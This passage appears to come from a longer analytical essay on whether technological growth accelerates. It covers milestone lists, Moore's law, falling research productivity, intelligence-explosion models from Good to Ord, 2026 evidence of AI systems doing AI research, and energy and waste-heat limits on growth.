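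A list of milestones can easily show acceleration without any law of history behind it, because people remember recent events in more detail and lump distant ones together. Modis counts the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects and reptiles as a single milestone, although they appeared over some 200 million years, but lists three milestones for the twentieth century alone. Splitting the early entry into five would have flattened the curve.

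Korotayev's evidence that the two lists are independent can also be read less favourably. Only the origin of life appears on both with essentially the same name and date. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. If the history of life contained a series of distinct jumps, two careful searches should have found mostly the same ones. The lists share their spacing, which is also the feature Modis and Panov were most free to choose.

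The exact dates depend on very few entries. Korotayev's equation gives a singular date of 2032 using only the gap after the Industrial Revolution. The gap after 1900 gives 2003, and the gap after 1950 gives 2042. Panov's last gap runs from 1950 to 1991 and gives a date within a few years of 2027. If he had chosen the smartphone of 2007 as his final revolution instead of the fall of communism, the last gap would have given a date in the 2050s.

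In a 2002 article, Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion from his list, that the pace of change had peaked and would decline. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it. A milestone soon followed by another must therefore have added a lot of complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and preferred the logistic, partly because nothing in nature grows without limit. The logistic curve's steepest point, after which growth slows, fell at about the present.

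Kurzweil replied that limits exist but are far away. He argued that when one S-curve levels off, engineers replace it with another, and he calculated that the physical limits on how much computation matter and energy can support would not become important before the twenty-second century. He answered the charge that he chose events arbitrarily by combining fifteen lists from different people and institutions, which show the same trend. But people who share a bias towards recent events will produce similar lists, so adding more lists does not remove the bias. Modis's logistic curve is no more reliable, because its turning point falls close to the date of the forecast, the same bias that Sandberg and colleagues found.

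### Fifty years of chips

Chips allow a much better test, because nobody has to decide which events to count. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the transistor count of the best chips as 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is a 33-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings in 50 years, which matches the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

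But part of this increase came from larger chips. The 1972 chip, Intel's 8008, measured about 14 square millimetres. The 2022 chip, Apple's M1 Ultra, has two pieces of silicon with a combined area of about 840 square millimetres. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose about 540,000-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. Density has risen even more slowly since. Nvidia's Rubin processor, introduced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. It has nearly three times as many transistors as the M1 Ultra but only about one and a half times the density, while four years of Moore's law should have quadrupled both.

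Growth in computing per dollar has slowed too. In 2001 Kurzweil explained that smaller transistors let a chip hold twice as many and run twice as fast. The gain in speed largely ended around 2005, when faster chips became too hot to cool. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is much slower than Kurzweil's one year, and slower than the two years he gives for 1950 to 1966. The RTX 5090, a consumer card that Nvidia released in 2025 for $1,999, performs almost the same number of ordinary 32-bit calculations per dollar as the RTX 4090 did in 2022. Most of its advantage for AI comes from using less precise 4-bit numbers, and engineers can reduce precision this way only once or twice more.

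Moore's law followed the S-curve Kurzweil expected and slowed at about the time he forecast. His law also requires a new technology to take over. He thought the next one would be three-dimensional computing, perhaps with carbon nanotube circuits. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in many layers, but processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. The four earlier transitions are some evidence that another will come, but they don't show that it will come on time.

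### The cost of each doubling

Even the steady doubling before 2022 took a rapidly growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it by splitting growth into two factors:

percentage growth = research productivity × research effort

They counted effort in "effective researchers", which is total spending on research divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This converts spending on laboratories and equipment into the number of such workers the same money would have hired. Research productivity is the growth per effective researcher. If Moore's law were self-sustaining, as Kurzweil's first pair of equations assumes, a fixed number of researchers could have kept it going.

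Doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since density kept growing at about 35% a year, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary of the study, gives the average fall as 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity every ten years. With a different measure of researchers' wages, the estimate is 5.6% a year.

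This result is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's model. When he added N to the equations, he made the growth rate proportional to the resources people devote to computing. An 18-fold increase in resources should therefore have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they improved at the same rate as before. N in his model is spending on computers rather than on research, but that spending also grew enormously over the same decades.

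Other fields show the same trend. Crop yields have risen by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while the research devoted to raising them has grown several times over. Thorstad cites a count of new medicines in which a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen to about a fortieth of its earlier level. By one measure, cotton research became more productive, and exceptions like this may be why Clancy called a review of this evidence *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

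Some economists doubt that percentage growth is the right measure of research productivity. In an OECD essay's example, research on American corn stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150. Researchers stayed equally productive measured in bushels, but percentage growth fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, so by that measure ideas had become harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the study, similarly questions why constant effort should produce constant percentage growth.

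The objection is fair when judging how useful research is, since an extra bushel feeds as many people now as it did in 1980. But it does not support the claim that technology accelerates, because a yield that rises by the same number of bushels each year grows linearly.

### Whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion

Thorstad uses these findings to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that an intelligence explosion will make AI systems far more intelligent than people. He argues that researchers in any field make the easy discoveries first, and that artificial researchers would also be left with the harder problems. He grants that a machine could master a large body of knowledge more easily than a person can, which would remove one reason research gets harder. But even a mild decline in research productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds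 of improvement.

He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs only ten times faster. Physical limits and high costs also slow progress. The smallest features of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He also doubts that better hardware brings a matching gain in intelligence, because exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting.

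The last point depends heavily on the scale. A 400-point rating advantage in chess means roughly ten-to-one odds of beating an opponent, and 800 points means a hundred to one, so a rating that rises in a straight line corresponds to odds that rise exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, which first appeared a year after his article, are such a measure, though only for software tasks.

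His argument from research productivity is stronger, but it needs a number. Bloom and his co-authors supply one by letting research become harder as technology A advances:

(1/A) dA/dt = cS/A^β

Here S is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For chips, β is only about 0.2, so each time density doubles, the next doubling takes about 15% more research effort. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly each year because density doubled so often. For the whole American economy, β is about 3, so each time productivity doubles, the next doubling takes roughly eight times as much research effort.

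If research effort S stays constant, the equation reduces to self-reinforcing growth with r = 1 − β, and the percentage growth rate falls. For chips it would fall gradually. If the industry had frozen its research at the 2014 level, the tenth doubling after that would have taken about eight years instead of two. If effort grows at a steady rate n, growth approaches an exponential rate of n/β, as it did in chips. Effort there grew by almost 7% a year, and 7% divided by 0.2 gives the observed growth of 35%. Exponential growth can therefore continue despite diminishing returns for as long as the number of researchers can keep rising.

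They can even be compatible with acceleration. Suppose that better technology also increases research effort, so that S is proportional to A^λ. Then

r = 1 + λ − β

and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. Something like this may have happened in the farming societies of Kremer's model, where a 1% improvement in technology could support 3% more people to think of new ideas. That makes λ equal to 3, which is enough to offset even the steep β of a modern economy.

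Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The disagreement is over whether research effort can grow quickly enough to overcome them. The number of human researchers cannot keep growing that quickly for long. At 7% growth a year, the chip industry would need about thirty times as many researchers in 2064 as in 2014, and the populations of most rich countries will soon be shrinking. Steady exponential growth would then give way to slower growth, unless AI systems take over the research.

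A technology that advances only through ever greater effort is also easier for rival countries to monitor, because hiring thousands of engineers, building factories and buying lithography machines takes years and is hard to hide. A country trying to judge whether a neighbour is about to leap ahead in chips can learn more from the neighbour's spending on them than from extrapolating past results. An unexpected discovery that made research much cheaper would be harder to detect.

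### Productivity in the richest economies

Kurzweil also expected acceleration to appear in economic statistics. He noted that American output per hour of work had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, reaching a rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He thought this was the start of the steep part of the curve, predicted that the underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, and concluded that share prices should triple. The essay appeared in January 2001, during the dot-com collapse. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015.

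A growth rate that doubled every decade from 2.4% would have reached about 15% by now. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity in the euro area has mostly grown by less than 1% a year since the 2008 financial crisis. Kurzweil warned that the statistics miss improvements in quality, and put the error at one percentage point a year or more. Adding one point to the US figure still gives only about 3%.

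These numbers contradict the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating. They are much weaker evidence about whether a country can become dangerous, because they average over parts of the economy that improve at very different rates. In the fifty years when the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, an American worker's hourly output only slightly more than doubled. Haircuts, nursing and house-building improved slowly and make up far more of the economy than chips do. A country that threatens its neighbours does so with its most advanced technologies, which can improve enormously while productivity growth stays at 2%.

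## AI systems that improve AI systems

The chip industry kept up its pace of improvement only by hiring ever more researchers, which no country can keep doing for long. AI systems might remove this limit. A company with an AI system that can do research can run thousands of copies of it. If the copies find ways to make the next system better or cheaper to run, the company can expand its research again without needing more human researchers. This is probably the strongest case for the first premise, that technological growth reinforces itself. Here the growing party is the company or its country, and the neighbours are other countries.

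### Good's argument and Solomonoff's equations

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965 by later writers), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* also quotes his forecast that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century.

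Good's argument gives a reason to think improvement would continue, but not to think it would go far. If each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the one before, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion depends on how large the gains are and how long each one takes.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on both. Ray Solomonoff was an American pioneer of machine learning who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, in units where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at the starting price.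 Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = bc

In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set b to 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + b(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) With a hundredth of the budget, c takes less than five times as long to reach infinity, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

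Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He said that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He also identified his most important assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. In his equations, a fixed number of researchers could achieve this forever, but the chip industry needed more researchers for every doubling.

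### The feedback equation

Current models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which allows for research getting harder. Ord sets out how recent writers have adapted it to AI. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number raises progress by only 41%, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating.

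As in the chip industry, the exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve to about 70% of its previous value.

To apply the equation to AI, researchers usually let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour the software gets out of a given amount of computing power, or "compute". If C is the compute available and AI systems do all the research, then

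L = CA

and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, r is again 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. Each improvement in software adds researchers, which accounts for the λ term, but also uses up the easier ideas, which accounts for the −β term.

Small changes in the two exponents have enormous effects. In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year.

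| Year | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (r = 0.7) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 5 | 21 | 148 | none |
| 10 | 102 | 22,026 | none |

The right-hand column reaches infinity after 3.3 years. In the left-hand column the growth rate falls steadily, to 25% a year by the tenth year, but the software still becomes about a hundred times as efficient, which might be enough to endanger a neighbour. The left-hand column assumes that nobody buys more chips. If compute grew at a steady rate g, software efficiency would eventually grow exponentially at a rate of λg/(β − λ), or about 1.7 times g.

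The model is narrower than Good's argument. Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion", in which researchers of roughly human ability become very numerous, rather than an increase in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But the model assumes that AI systems already do all the research, and the loop is weaker while people still do an essential part of it.

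### How short a generation can get

Equations of this kind assume that every improvement can be used immediately to make the next one. But someone has to train a new model or build a new chip first, and Ord's paper of August 2026 shows how much this delay matters. Suppose each round of growth adds the square of the present level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in the time one round takes. In rounds, the level has only doubled by then. It goes on to grow far faster than exponentially, but it stays finite after any number of rounds, so there is no finite-time singularity.

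Ord proves that a process with rounds reaches a singularity only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. If the first round takes a year, the next half a year and the next a quarter, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are then enough, because their sum grows without limit. But if the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total time is also infinite, so there is no singularity, even if each gain is much larger than the one before.

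A singularity depends on generation times falling towards zero, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but doing this repeatedly gains little unless the underlying model also changes. Training a better model from scratch takes months, and designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI systems could shorten many of these generation times, for instance by finding ways to train models with less computation, but processing training data, running experiments and building factories would still take time.

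If generation times stop getting shorter while each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord expects roughly this pattern, with growth speeding up as AI systems take over from people, continuing exponentially at the pace of machines, and finally levelling off. The exponential stage could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

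These results also limit what outsiders can learn from measurements. If monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% continues in the same pattern, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite, although its start looks like that of a hyperbola. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### How strong the loop is, and whether compute limits it

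Whether r exceeds 1 depends on whether λ/β does, and estimates of that ratio vary widely. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a value of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, taken from a study of research productivity by Bloom and his co-authors. This is far too low for research alone to produce hyperbolic growth. For chips, where β is about 0.2 if duplicated effort is ignored, the ratio is about 5, but making chips also requires factories. The ratio for AI software probably lies between these two. In a 2025 model, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which leaves open whether r exceeds 1.

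Another approach measures how much AI already helps researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) summarises a 2026 analysis by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. In that analysis, each extra point on the index has to increase effective research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain itself, but reports of how much AI speeds up research suggested an increase of about 9%. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, is more sceptical, and estimates that today's feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

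Much of the disagreement about the future concerns compute. Researchers have to train something to test a new idea for training AI, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. The feedback equation leaves out this constraint. Suppose that research needs both labour and experiments, and that labour accounts for a share s of what drives progress. If the number of experiments is fixed, r becomes 1 + sλ − β. In the table's explosive case, where λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, setting s to one half lowers r from 1.3 to 0.9, and growth is no longer explosive. This version still assumes that extra thinking can replace some experiments. If it could not, compute would set a hard limit on the speed of progress, like the slow tenth of a computation in Thorstad's argument.

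The best reply is that a better researcher gets more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on compute, and this skill has improved quickly. They calculate that if the improvement carries over to the leading companies and AI directs every experiment, progress would sustain itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible. The result depends heavily on full automation. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

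AI companies' researchers seem to think compute matters a great deal. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They apparently valued a given share of compute more than the same share of their colleagues. OpenAI also thinks compute could become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

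More reasoning may be able to replace some experiments, but it is unclear how much reasoning this takes. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system, Claude Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle. It then needed about 28% less compute to get the same results but cost 53% more in total, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain.

### Explosive economic growth

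An explosion in AI software might spread to the rest of the economy. Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could cause "explosive growth", which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Societies stopped turning extra output into more labour when richer people began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do any job a person can, a society could turn output into labour again by building more of them, and growth should speed up as it did before.

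He also made the argument in terms of capital, meaning machines and buildings. Adding laptops stops being useful once everybody has one. AI systems would provide the users as well as the laptops, so investment could keep paying off.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how demanding these assumptions are. When AI systems can replace workers, an economy can increase everything it needs for production by investing. If it doubles all its machines and artificial workers, output should roughly double, since it could build a copy of every factory. Better ideas then raise output further. At the rate ideas get harder to find in the American economy, growth would be hyperbolic even if doubling all those inputs raised output by only a little over 60%. So economists who accept these standard models cannot rule out explosive growth just by pointing to diminishing returns in research.

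According to a second calculation, growth could become explosive even without new ideas. The calculation puts the human brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices used, matching that for a year would have cost around $15,000. An economy could then grow by more than 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output, roughly the share Western countries have often saved. This assumes that software is as efficient as a brain and that artificial workers are as productive as the average American in every job, including physical ones.

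Economists have mostly not expected such rapid growth. In the survey of experts on long-run growth that Davidson consulted, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not raise the possibility of advanced AI, so their answers reflect their default expectations more than their views on his argument.

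Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones objected more specifically that if a few essential tasks are hard to automate, they hold back the whole economy however productive everything else becomes. Caring for people may be one such task, if patients want a human to do it. Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments could have a similar effect. Davidson replied that there would be huge incentives to remove such obstacles and that a single country could do it. He also pointed out that some businesses already grow by 30% a year. That comparison is weak because a business can hire staff and buy parts from a much larger economy around it, which the world as a whole cannot do.

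The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics and found none. Davidson took this as good evidence against explosive growth within about twenty years. He put the overall probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, combining a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. However, a country could become dangerous long before its economy grew by 30% a year, because weapons research and cyberattacks can speed up even if hospitals and building sites do not.

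### AI systems as researchers in 2026

AI companies already use AI systems for much of their research. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours they worked, according to Help Net Security. In June, the agents had been doing less work than the researchers. From March to October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

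That is strong evidence that AI systems do more of the work, but weaker evidence that AI improves faster as a result. Agents may mainly do work that researchers would otherwise have skipped, and at OpenAI they rarely did the high-level planning. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June that humans make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The two companies may be counting different kinds of decision. Anthropic also said that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

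Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, published in October, tests how well AI systems choose experiments, the skill that matters most if compute is scarce. It has eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. In each, an AI system designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every contestant, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same chip and coding agent but could not use AI to plan. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each of 20 AI systems with the best human attempt at each problem.

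Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest system, matched the expert results with 2.3 times less compute (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. On this measure, the leading systems improved twofold every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Another measure from the same attempts shows no acceleration, although such an abrupt change looks like the start of an explosion. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much compute they took, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true if progress on a problem slows the longer someone works on it. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 hours on a final improvement of 5%. A system whose results are slightly better at every stage could then reach the expert's final score in half the time, so a modest gain in quality would look like a large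 gain in speed. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI progress needs the same results sooner or results that nobody has reached before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the AI systems' final submissions for originality. None contained a component that was wholly new to the scientific literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so this is weak evidence that AI systems can only recombine what people have found. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention. In a smaller trial, hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the performance of two systems, but the trial had only four problems, so the drop could have been chance.

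**Improving a known score.** In an August study by Anthropic, automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models. They searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it for about half an hour on one chip. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, they improved the scores on all ten. The best automated method overtook those proposed by experienced human researchers within six hours on average, and the automated work cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. Anthropic acknowledged that the method is only as good as the benchmarks, which people still have to write.

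AI systems did much worse at open-ended research, where they had no score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, a budget of $3,000, and access to chips and the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would for a conference, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections (R&D World, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*).

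The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they made poor decisions. They dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found serious faults, they added caveats instead of changing course. Neither used half its budget, so compute did not limit them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the same kinds of failure.

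**Inventing a method.** The more efficient attempts in TasteVal mostly combined published methods without changing them. AI systems seldom altered the methods they borrowed. No system before GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than one of the 30 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified for each system, while the human experts did so in 8% of theirs.

New methods seem to matter more than refinements of existing ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2024 people devised Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have contributed mainly by carrying out known strategies better. If the easy improvements run out, progress that depends on them will slow, which is what a large β means.

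AI has done much better at deep discovery in mathematics. OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Naam counts this proof, and the counterexamples that AI systems have found to major conjectures, as "narrow superintelligence".

Naam argues that this kind of success will not automatically carry over to AI research. A computer can check a proof with certainty, using few resources and no physical experiments, and AI systems can practise on unlimited examples. This helps explain the other results of 2026, in which AI systems did well when a score quickly showed whether an idea worked, and badly when they had to judge for themselves which idea deserved a week of compute. Still, the proof makes it hard to argue that AI systems are inherently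 incapable of deep work.

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, have risen faster than almost any other indicator. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is longer still. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. The post attributes this acceleration to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and predicts that growth will slow once that spending is already a large part of the total. If so, the acceleration came from higher spending, not from AI systems improving one another.

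Ord has a different objection, which is that time horizons resemble an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs between breakdowns. A system that cuts its mistakes from one in 100 steps to one in 200 can attempt tasks about twice as long. A system that never made mistakes would have an infinite time horizon, but it would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, not infinitely intelligent. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough, as its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges.

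### Current forecasts

The earliest forecasts come from AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could arrive by the end of 2026. OpenAI officially aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company depends on investors, so it may have an incentive to predict fast progress, but it did meet its previous goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

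Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive the independent forecasts are to their inputs. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the settings that the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, preferred in August 2026. The model gave even odds that AI far beyond human ability would exist by mid-2030. When they put in TasteVal's figure for how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments, that date moved to late 2028. The change also raised, from 51% to 88%, the chance that better choice of experiments alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it relies on a trend that was ten months old. It also assumes that skill at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal does not test, improves just as fast.

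Naam expects extremely rapid progress but no sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The evidence from 2026 fits that position better than it fits an explosion already under way. But the early stage of an explosion might look the same, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI stays weak while people make the important decisions and could strengthen quickly once they no longer need to.

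It may not matter much to a neighbour whether research keeps accelerating or speeds up only once. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. A rival country that took two years to notice and respond would face twenty years' worth of new technology.

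## Energy limits and the absence of visible alien civilizations

The first premise, that growth continues for a long time, depends partly on how much energy a civilization can use. Physics limits that amount, and AI systems that speed up research still run on electricity. The absence of visible alien civilizations is also relevant to this premise, because a neighbouring civilization, meaning one around another star, should be easy to notice if it had kept growing for millions of years.

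### Four centuries of growth

The world used just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Energy use has grown sixfold in 75 years, or about 2.4% a year. Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, starts from the 2.9% a year at which American energy use has grown since 1650, and lowers it to 2.3% because growth is then almost exactly tenfold per century. That is also close to the recent world rate. The time needed to reach any limit is

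years = 100 × log₁₀(limit ÷ present use)

Applied to today's energy use, this gives the following dates.

| Energy use | Watts | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Output of solar panels covering all land, at 20% efficiency | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 250 |
| All sunlight falling on Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 390 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,330 |
| Output of 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10³⁷ | 2,430 |

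To capture all of the Sun's output, a civilization would have to surround the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Murphy calculates that a shell 4 millimetres thick, at Earth's distance from the Sun, would use as much material as there is in the Earth.

A bigger supply of fuel postpones these dates surprisingly little. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could supply energy for 25 billion years at today's rate of use, but for less than 900 years if use grew 2.3% a year.

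Nachtrieb and Smith also suggest that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, it would take about 60 years to match the sunlight falling on Earth and about 200 to match the Sun's total output. But their 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world total in 2024. Small industries often grow at rates they cannot maintain once they are large.

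### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the warming as

ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)]^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the planet's temperature without the waste heat (288 kelvin, or 15 °C, for Earth), Q is the waste heat per square metre of surface, A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3), and S is the strength of the sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre).

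Waste heat, Q, is currently about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. With 2.3% growth, the warming from waste heat alone would reach 6 °C in about 270 years. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of that size causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide. After about 360 years the warming would reach 42 °C, when the planet could start losing its water. Fusion would not help, because the limit comes from the heat, not a shortage of fuel.

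Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. But perfectly black panels over the whole planet would also absorb the 30% of sunlight it now reflects, and would warm it by about 27 °C.

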